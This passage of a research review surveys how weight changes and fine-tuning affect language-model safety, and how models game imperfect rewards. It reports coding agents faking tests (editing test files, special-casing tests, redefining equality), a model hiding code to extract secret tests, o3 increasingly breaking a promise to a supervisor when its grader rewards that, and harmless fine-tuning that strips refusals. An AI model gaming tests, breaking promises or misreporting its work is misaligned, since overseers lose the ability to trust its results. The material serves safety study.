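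A few slices cover little of a space with billions of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues also ran a statistical test. They added random noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.01 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. They concluded with 99% confidence that noise of this size leaves the model's AdvBench score unchanged in more than 90% of all directions. Forty-four random directions in a row without a change would be enough for that conclusion. They also found that basins widen as models grow. A model with half a billion weights gets worse gradually as the noise increases, while larger models hold steady up to some noise level and then degrade abruptly.

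Part of the flatness comes from the scoring. A benchmark marks each answer right or wrong, so a model's probabilities can shift somewhat without changing any marks. When Chen and colleagues scored the probabilities instead, the curve was smooth, with no flat floor. They argue that scoring isn't the whole explanation, because models inside a basin often word an answer differently and still get it right.

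In the Llama and Qwen models that Chen and colleagues tested, the safety basin is about as wide as the basin for basic language ability. A random change big enough to destroy the refusals therefore also destroys the model's competence, and the result is not a high-performing policy. The Mistral model has a much narrower safety basin, so at some step sizes a random change can produce a model that still works but no longer refuses.

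In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the basin is equally wide in every direction. They computed an alignment direction by subtracting a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterward, and a harmful direction by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples and recording which way its weights moved. The table shows how far they could move three models' weights in each direction before the models stopped refusing.

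| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues found that the basin is narrow along the harmful direction, which lies at almost exactly 90° to the alignment direction, but wide along random directions, which lie at about 89.5° to it. Being at right angles to the alignment direction is therefore not what makes a direction harmful, since nearly every direction in a space this large is almost at right angles to any given one. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a narrow corridor, in which moving along the alignment direction is safe and moving at right angles to it is dangerous. They use this picture to constrain fine-tuning, but their measurements support only part of it.

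### Random changes that improve a model

Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that the random neighbors of a large model vary much more in skill than the flat floor for refusals suggests. They made hundreds of randomly altered copies of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, typically using noise of σ = 0.005, and measured the share of copies that did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

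These shares are less striking than they look, because about half of the copies would match or beat the original if the noise only shuffled which problems a model gets right. Most of the rise could therefore come from larger models tolerating noise better, which agrees with the widening basins. But Gan and Isola also found that the share of copies beating the original by a clear margin, such as five points, grew with model size. Changes that helped a lot with one task tended to hurt on others.

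Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They make up to 5,000 altered copies of a model, test each on 200 problems, keep the best 50 and combine their answers by vote. In most comparisons the method did as well as standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K it brought a model with 3 billion weights to 86.7%. Of those 86.7 points, 12.3 came from problems the original model had got wrong and 19.0 from problems it had solved but answered in the wrong format.

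If random changes to a model's weights so often make it better at math, they might also often make it harmful. Gan and Isola raise the possibility of "thickets of personalities", but their tasks cover math, programming, stories, chemistry and questions about images, and none measures harmful behavior.

In October 2026, a second group challenged the idea that experts lie hidden in the nearby weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains, then obtained them without changing any weights. Before a language model picks its next word, or part of a word, it gives every candidate a score. Dufour and colleagues drew a random number for each candidate, added those numbers to the scores at every step, and treated each set of random numbers as one "copy". Selection and voting worked as before. On MATH-500, a set of competition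 problems, this raised a 7-billion-weight model from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with altered weights.

The methods behave alike because a small change in the weights acts mainly by shifting the final scores, wherever in the network it occurs. A linear approximation of those shifts reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which a weight change altered the model's top choice. For strong models, even the selection step adds little. Sampling the unaltered model repeatedly and taking a vote scored 77.7% on MATH-500.

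Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful structure may still exist near a model's weights. Their language experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, well below the sizes at which Gan and Isola found the densest improvements. Their argument mostly concerns the gains from selecting and voting, and it doesn't overturn the counts of single copies that beat the original.

Dufour and colleagues did not measure harmful behavior either. Someone could take the copies that match the original on ordinary tasks, give them harmful requests and count how many exceed a set failure rate. That would directly show how often a random high-performing neighbor is unacceptable. Chen and colleagues provide a partial answer for refusals, which they found changed little in a model of the same family at twice the noise. Refusals may be more stable than math scores because a safety-trained model is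 much more likely to refuse a blatant request than to comply, whereas on many math problems it gives the right and wrong answers similar probabilities.

### Harmless training data that weakens refusals

The training data determine the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Chen and colleagues recount an early experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers given by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. Harmless data can have a similar effect, which is more surprising, and a developer may not think to look for it.

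In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. Attack success rates rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

Other groups report smaller effects. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on ordinary tasks. Attacks on the model succeeded 1.5% of the time before this training, 7.6% after training on math problems, and 30.9% after training on summaries of chat conversations. Differences in the starting models may explain the gap. Guo and colleagues apparently did at least some of their models' safety training themselves, and that training may have been lighter than a large developer's.

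The damage is selective because refusals depend on fewer directions in weight space than knowledge does. Guo and colleagues measured how sharply a model's answers respond to small changes in each part of the network. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning, sensitivity in part of the last layer had grown 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science. The fine-tuned model still produced an internal signal for refusing, but a signal for complying rose earlier and higher. Starting the answer with a standard refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing the weights.

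Fine-tuning also shrinks the region around the model's weights in which it stays safe. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples each and compared their VISAGE scores. The original model scored 78.5 and had an attack success rate of 2.1%. A copy trained on randomly chosen examples scored 57.0, with a success rate of 12.7%. Training on the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, gave a score of 48.8 and a rate of 18.4%, while training on examples with middling gradients gave 65.5 and 5.8%. Many of the worst examples were questions with very short answers, unlike the model's usual long replies.

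Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of examples hardly mattered. Both results can be right, because Guo and colleagues sorted examples by how much their gradients conflict with refusing, whereas Bach and colleagues sorted them by size. Either way, someone checking the training data for harmful content would find nothing to remove.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, identified when harmless data does the most damage. Training a model to answer harmless requests that it wrongly refuses teaches it to replace refusals with answers, as harmful fine-tuning does. They found that this change extends to harmful requests only when the model initially refuses a large share of the training requests and has no superficial way to tell them apart from others. If a simple cue marks the training requests, the model can learn to ignore the cue and keep refusing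 everything else.

In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the model initially refused two sets of harmless examples at almost the same rate, 91% and 94%, but only the second set had a simple cue. The model answered 69% of AdvBench's harmful requests after training on the first set and 5% after training on the second. Across nine such sets, the initial refusal rate alone hardly predicted how many harmful requests the model would answer after training (rank correlation 0.10). Among the three sets without a cue, however, harmful answers rose from 11% to 32% to 69% as the initial refusal rate rose from 33% to 43% to 91%.

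Wang and colleagues ran each of these versions only once, so the small differences mean little, but a fourteenfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Their measure counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply is useless. A fuller version of the method also weakened safety substantially in separate tests of three models on three sets of harmful requests, in which another language model judged how harmful the replies were.

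### Narrow training that spreads

Training a model on bad answers in one field can change its behavior in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a safety-trained model fine-tuned on code with security flaws gave misaligned answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found the same effect with other narrow data, such as risky financial advice.

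Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues added their own comparison, using chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. They trained one model on the highest-rated answer to each question and another on the lowest-rated. Both became broadly misaligned, but the low-rated answers did more damage. Some of the misalignment therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on unfamiliar data of any kind, as in the experiments with harmless examples.

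Misalignment also spreads unevenly. On a scale where 100 is harmless, scores within a single set of evaluation questions can range from 73 to 99. A model's activations on a question before the narrow training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterward.

A model trained on bad financial advice can fit the data by giving bad advice only about money, or by behaving worse in general. If policies of the first kind lie close to policies of the second, a slightly different training run might reach the first kind instead. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the data at least as well as the other and behaved better.

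The experiments produced no strong cases. The largest advantage in behavior shrank steadily with more answers per run, as chance differences do. In most of the experiments, misalignment increased as the model fitted the bad data more closely.

This is weak evidence that no better-behaved solution exists. The search covered one model and one dataset, and varied only the schedule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum. They also cite work showing that the general solution is more stable than the narrow one and easier to reach in training, which implies that a narrow solution can exist. The experiment does suggest that a developer can't count on ordinary variation between training runs to find it.

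### Restoring refusals with one example

Deliberately chosen weight changes can also make a model safer. Zhang, He and colleagues took models that had stopped refusing harmful requests and trained each on a single example, a harmful question followed by a refusal. They selected it from 256 candidates with an algorithm that looks for the example that best restores the original model's behavior. Ten passes over it took a minute or two of computing time.

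| Model | Attack success, original model | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked equally well after training on harmless tasks, and the models kept almost all of what they had learned from those tasks. It also worked on GPT-4.1, where ordinary fine-tuning had raised the attack success rate from 0% to 12.4%. That repair used ten examples because that is the minimum OpenAI's service accepts.

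All three models in the table ended up refusing more than they had originally, so the example did more than undo the damage. The models' scores on general tests of knowledge and conversation stayed the same, but those tests don't measure whether a model also began to refuse harmless requests. The refusal test consisted of 330 attempts, and zero successes in that many is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.9%.

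Zhang, He and colleagues compared the gradients of safe and harmful examples to explain why one example is enough. Only a few directions matter for safety, and the most important ones point almost exactly opposite to the harmful gradients. This fits with Guo and colleagues' finding that the signal for refusing survives fine-tuning, so the example only has to strengthen it.

The result resembles the favorable kind of interleaving that Christiano mentioned, in which some acceptable model lies near any given model, but it covers a much smaller class of models. Each repaired model had been safe shortly before, and the repair used behavior learned in earlier safety training. It doesn't follow that one example would fix a model that had never learned to refuse.

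### Why one constant shift changes so much

All these experiments get large changes in behavior from very little training. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a general explanation. At each layer, a network represents an input x as a list of numbers, h(x). Fine-tuning changes that list, and Gröger and colleagues split the change into two parts:

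h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = v + r(x).

Here v is the average change over all inputs, which makes it constant, and r(x) is the remainder for input x. They did this for 18 language models on 26 tasks and behaviors, mostly using LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. On the 17 tasks that test knowledge and reasoning, the constant part made up 83% of the change, measured by squared length. When they kept only the constant part of what LoRA adds, the models retained 85% of the improvement.

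They then trained the constant part directly, as one list of numbers per layer that the network adds to every input. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the constant part has about 40,000 adjustable numbers and LoRA has 9.2 million.

A constant shift can't contain the answers to different questions. According to Gröger and colleagues, the original model can already perform the task, and the shift puts it into a state in which it does. Later layers combine the shift with each input, so the same shift can have different effects on different questions. The constant part retained only 74% of the gain on two behaviors that were arbitrary rules no model could have learned beforehand, such as a made-up cipher. This exception supports their account. The shift also acts mostly while the model reads the question.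 LoRA kept 83% of its benefit when active only during reading, but 12% when active only during the answer.

None of the 26 tasks and behaviors involves harm, so applying this result to refusals is an extrapolation. Safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves most of its knowledge of harmful subjects in place. If the model can already both answer and refuse, a small constant shift might be enough to switch between them. This would explain why training on 100 harmless examples can remove refusals and training on one safe example can restore them.

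A constant shift might also explain emergent misalignment, because a shift that the network applies to every input will not stay within the subject of the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found some evidence of this: narrow training shifted the network's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. The random numbers that Dufour and colleagues add at the end of the network are also a constant shift.

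### Nearby starting points, different outcomes

Researchers can also change the weights before training starts and see where training ends. Ly and Gong found the riddled basins described earlier this way, and their small model shows how riddling arises. If two neurons start with identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. The weight settings in which the two neurons are identical form a plane, and training that starts on this plane never leaves it.

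At a high learning rate, the weights on this plane wander chaotically without settling. When a run starts just off the plane, its distance from the plane shrinks by about 2% per step on average, but it grows over 29% of 32-step stretches and even over 0.7% of 512-step stretches. So however close to the plane a run starts, some of its neighbors move away for long enough to end up somewhere else. This is the model with the uncertainty exponent of 0.080.

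Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 networks of more realistic kinds to classify images or identify positive film reviews. Their main example is an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, half of them with random labels. During training, some neurons in its last hidden layer shrink to nothing, and Ly and Gong define the outcome as the set of neurons that vanish. A single grid of starting points led to 1,772 different outcomes.

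The exponent for this network was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude. Bringing two starting points ten billion times closer together therefore reduced the chance of different outcomes by no more than about 5%. Ly and Gong got the same exponent on a processor that repeats its calculations exactly, so accumulated random errors don't explain the result. When they compared the trained networks' predictions instead, the exponents were also near zero.

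These are the only experiments here that show fine interleaving at every scale the researchers could reach, but they concern starting points and don't measure harm. To test whether the result also holds for harm, researchers would have to train many pairs of models from starting weights a distance ε apart, keep the pairs in which both perform well, and record how often only one model exceeds a set rate of harm. Repeating this for smaller and smaller ε would give an exponent for acceptability.

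Even that would describe only the starting points. To find out whether acceptable and unacceptable trained policies are interleaved, a researcher would have to change the trained weights by ε, without further training, and check whether the verdict changes. The safety-basin experiments do this for a few fairly large values of ε, but they don't estimate an exponent.

Either measurement would need a precise estimate of the rate of harm. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model that samples its answers fails exactly 1% of the time. On 520 requests it will typically fail between 3 and 7 times, so two identical models could easily get opposite verdicts. Such errors don't become rarer as ε shrinks, so an experiment with imprecise estimates would find an exponent near zero even if the boundary were smooth.

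### Random directions and the worst direction

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight of a 7-billion-weight model moves it a distance of about 840, and most such steps leave its refusals intact. When Chen and colleagues instead used an optimizer to find the worst direction, every ability they tested, including refusal, collapsed at the shortest distance they tried. The boundary is therefore closer than that distance, but the experiment didn't measure how much closer.

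As with images, a flat boundary could produce a large difference of this kind. If only one in a million random changes at σ = 0.01 destroyed the refusals, Ford and colleagues' formula would put a flat boundary about 0.048 away, roughly 1/18,000 of the length of the noise.

To see where fine-tuning falls between these extremes, Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B toward three fine-tuned versions of itself. The landscape toward the developer's later version, which was trained on data similar to the original's, looked much as it does in random directions. The basin was narrower and steeper toward a version trained on a public set of harmless instructions. Refusals collapsed quickly toward a version trained for just ten steps on harmful examples.

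A step in the harmful direction is harder for an overseer to detect than a step in the worst direction the optimizer found. The optimizer's step ruins the whole model, which any test of ability would reveal. But the ten steps of harmful training left the model's scores in math, coding and general knowledge intact, so the new policy performs about as well as the old one, and only a test of its refusals can tell them apart.

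## Experiments that optimize an imperfect reward

Researchers picked the training data in the fine-tuning experiments, but in reinforcement learning a grader scores the model's answers, and the scores determine how the weights change. The grader may be a program that runs tests or a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy reward, and Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy misranks some pairs of policies. The implications for interleaving depend on how far a policy has to move from good behavior before optimizing the proxy does damage.

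### Distant and nearby ways to game a reward

In 2016, OpenAI described an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes something similar in Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on.

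These policies are very different from the intended ones. The circling boat rarely visits most of the places a racing boat passes through, so their occupancy measures barely overlap. Such cases show that bad policies can score highly, but those policies could still all be far from the good ones.

Coding agents can game a reward with much smaller changes. In an example adapted from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a user asks for a function that checks whether a number is prime, but a faulty test requires the function to reject 7. An honest agent writes a correct function and fails the test. A gaming agent writes the same function with one extra line that returns "false" for 7, so the two programs differ only on that number.

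Only cases like the prime checker can be evidence of fine interleaving. Even these are weaker evidence than they seem, because similar programs can come from dissimilar policies. A model that always adds the extra line may have a large KL divergence from a model that almost never does.

### How quality changes with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the distance directly. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against one small reward model at a time, tracking both the small model's score and the gold reward.

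They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which moves the policy ln n − (n − 1)/n nats from where it started. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

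reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

R is measured in standard deviations of the gold reward, and the original policy has R = 0. α determines the early gains, and β determines how fast proxy errors reduce them. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. The coefficients in this table are illustrative.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sample coefficients | α = 0.6, β = 0.1 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 |
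| Formula for d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Value of d at the peak | 3 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 9 nats | 55 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 0.90 | 1.48 |
| KL divergence where the gain is gone | 36 nats | 403 nats |

Reaching 9 nats by best-of-n takes about 22,000 answers to each question. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

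The curves do not drop suddenly. In the best-of-n example, the gold reward stays within about 11% of its peak anywhere between 4 and 16 nats, so a developer who optimizes slightly past the peak loses little gold reward. This is evidence against fine interleaving in average quality, at least along the path that an optimizer takes. Rare harm hardly affects an average, so these curves are not evidence about it.

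Results for individual questions are much less orderly. Gao and colleagues give the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" for increasing values of n. At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.95 over the same range. Good and bad answers alternated as the proxy score rose, and the curve became smooth only after averaging over many questions.

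Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls. If the gold reward is also normally distributed, picking answers with higher proxy scores always raises it on average, though by less than the proxy score rises, and by half as much if the gold reward and the noise have equal variances. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which puts the peak farther from the starting policy. Under simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model k times would put the peak of the reinforcement learning curve k times as far from the starting policy.

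Each of these peaks describes the direction in which one optimizer moved against one reward model, so none of them sets a KL distance within which policies are safe. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare different methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal.

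*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can usefully move given the amount of preference data behind the proxy. They assume that gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the gain over the original policy is at most about

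σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further than about ln(pM) nats brings no further gain and risks optimizing the proxy's errors. If p is 1, then 300,000 comparisons support a move of about 12.6 nats, and ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judges, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, and a curve based on ln M accounted for 99.0%. The results are therefore better evidence that the peak grows slowly with M than that it grows as √(ln M). The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a new policy.

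The part of the proof involving K also applies to losses. A policy within K nats of the original has an average reward at most σ√(2K) lower, which is 0.1σ at K = 0.005. If rewards follow a bell curve, average quality therefore can't drop sharply right next to a good policy. But catastrophic losses need not follow a bell curve, and this bound fails for the heavy-tailed returns in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

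### Abrupt changes as agents become more capable

While Gao and colleagues varied how hard they optimized, Pan and colleagues varied how capable the agent was. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations (traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and Riverraid) and trained networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size.

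In one traffic simulation, a network controls cars that merge onto a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the flawed reward is high average speed. Smaller networks merge their cars, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. This raises the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer brake, but the passengers on the ramp never arrive.

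Greater capability had similar effects when it came from longer training, finer control of the car or more frequent testing for infections in the epidemic. The flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of the simulations, so a flawed reward didn't have to be obviously bad to cause damage.

A sudden drop of this kind is a problem for developers who extrapolate from smaller models, but it is not evidence that the good policy and the bad one are close together. Merging and stopping are very different behaviors, and the larger network learned a high-scoring policy that the smaller one had not. Xu's result on small changes in reward involves a similar jump between distant policies.

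Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could pick out the problematic policies among 10 to 23 others by how much their action probabilities differed from those of one trusted policy. This would work perfectly if problematic policies were always farther from the trusted policy than acceptable ones. In the epidemic simulation, problematic and acceptable policies could be paired in 42 ways. The problematic policy had the larger average distance (measured by a symmetric relative of KL divergence) in only 19 of those pairs, which is slightly worse than chance.

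A second detector used a slightly different distance measure and took its range over an episode instead of its average. It got 37 of the 42 pairs right. This suggests that the problematic policies acted much like the trusted one on most days and very differently on a few. No single detector worked well on all five tasks. The tests were easier than real ones would be, because one of the researchers had labeled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous cases.

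### Coding agents that fake their tests

Zhong and colleagues measured how often language models cheat on tests that cannot be passed honestly. They had a language model alter the tests in two standard sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests. An agent could pass only by cheating, so its pass rate was its cheating rate.

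OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug fixes, when one expected value in the tests was wrong. It cheated on 54% when the tests contradicted each other, and on 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong value. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The cheating methods ranged from crude to subtle. Claude models mostly edited the test files. OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognized a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the tasks based on real bug fixes.

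The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often the models cheated. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. On the original, solvable problems, the prompts made no statistically significant difference to performance. An evaluation limited to those problems would therefore have given GPT-5 about the same score with either prompt.

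We can use these figures to estimate roughly how far apart the two policies are if we treat GPT-5 with each prompt as a separate policy and suppose the two differ only in how often they cheat. On a task with contradictory tests, the KL divergence of the policy that cheats 92% of the time from the one that cheats 1% of the time is about 4 nats, the same as from picking the best of about 140 answers. If only one task in 1,000 has such tests, the average over all tasks is 0.004 nats. Picking the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19 nats, nearly 50 times as much.

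By this measure, an honest agent and a gaming agent can be very close, because they differ only in rare situations. Their overall cheating rates are therefore close too. The honest agent cheats on 1 in 100,000 tasks and the gaming agent on about 1 in 1,100. An overseer who tolerates cheating on up to 1 in 100 tasks would accept both, but one with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would accept only the honest agent. Faking a unit test is seldom catastrophic, so the cheating rate overstates how often these models are unacceptable in the sense used here.

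When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but made the agents worse at the original tasks.

In a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software (evaluation cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

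### Gaming that spreads to other behavior

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to game its graders can also become misaligned in other ways. They studied environments from Anthropic's production training, which can accidentally reward gaming. Højmark and colleagues attribute the effect to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Misalignment spread similarly in the narrow fine-tuning experiments, but there researchers had supplied the bad answers.

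In a method called inoculation prompting, developers add a line to the training prompt that permits or requests gaming the grader. The model still learns to game the grader, but less misalignment appears elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy and cite later work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common remedies can leave misalignment hidden until a cue in the context triggers it.

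Training with the same reward can reinforce the same gaming under either prompt and still produce models that behave differently elsewhere. A developer therefore can't tell from the training score which of the two models a run has produced. How far apart the two models' weights are is a separate question.

### Two policies that agree throughout training

One policy might do what its developers intend, while another does whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, both policies take the same actions and earn the same reward, so the KL divergence between them, averaged over training episodes, is zero and their occupancy measures are identical. They act differently only where the grader rewards something other than what the user or developer wants.

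Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency reward-seeking. To measure it, they change what a model has learned about its grader and check whether its behavior changes to match. They don't describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, because models may recognize this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, identified one such prompt as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

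Instead, they fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reverse the two. The documents never show an AI following either preference. If R₁ is how often the first copy writes in a given style that its grader rewards, and R₂ is how often the second copy writes in that style when its users prefer it, the measure is

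gap = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The method was usually right about models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The exception was the model trained to please users, which had a slightly positive gap in three of four evaluations.

They then applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader grew during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

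Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap |
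|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A gap of 4.2 means the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high in one condition as in the other. Early in training, they were about twice as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, showed the same pattern.

These results cover one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. As a side effect, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking at the early stage to well below its level before the fine-tuning, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but it doesn't easily explain why the difference between the two sets grew so much.

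Other models gave mixed results. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one feature of coding style, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in a version of Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, since the documents might have failed to change what the model acts on. Still, the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that the o3 trend holds for all models.

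### Whether more varied training separates them

One reply is that if the two policies differ only where the grader and the user disagree, developers can separate them by including more of those situations in training and using a grader that scores them correctly.

Better graders do help, and the reason can be put in a formula. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning changes the frequency of a trait according to the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if each round of training multiplies the probability of each answer in proportion to a weight w, and z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, then

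change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / average of w.

A trait spreads if answers that have it tend to score higher, even if the reward doesn't explicitly include it. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched language models' traits during training.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve working out what the grader checks, and those answers score 0.6 on average while the rest score 0.5. If the weight w is the score, one round of reweighting raises the share to 11.8%, and 24 rounds raise it to 90%. If a better grader cuts the 0.6 average to 0.505, the same rise takes about 440 rounds. A perfect grader removes the advantage, and the share stays at 10%. Better graders therefore slow or stop the spread of reward-seeking, but they reverse it only if thinking about the grader also lowers the score.

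Training on more varied tasks has the same limitation. On a new task with a correct grader, a competent reward-seeker gets the full reward by doing what the user wants, so the reward still doesn't favor the intended policy over reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues make this point in arguing that broader training data may not remove reward-seeking.

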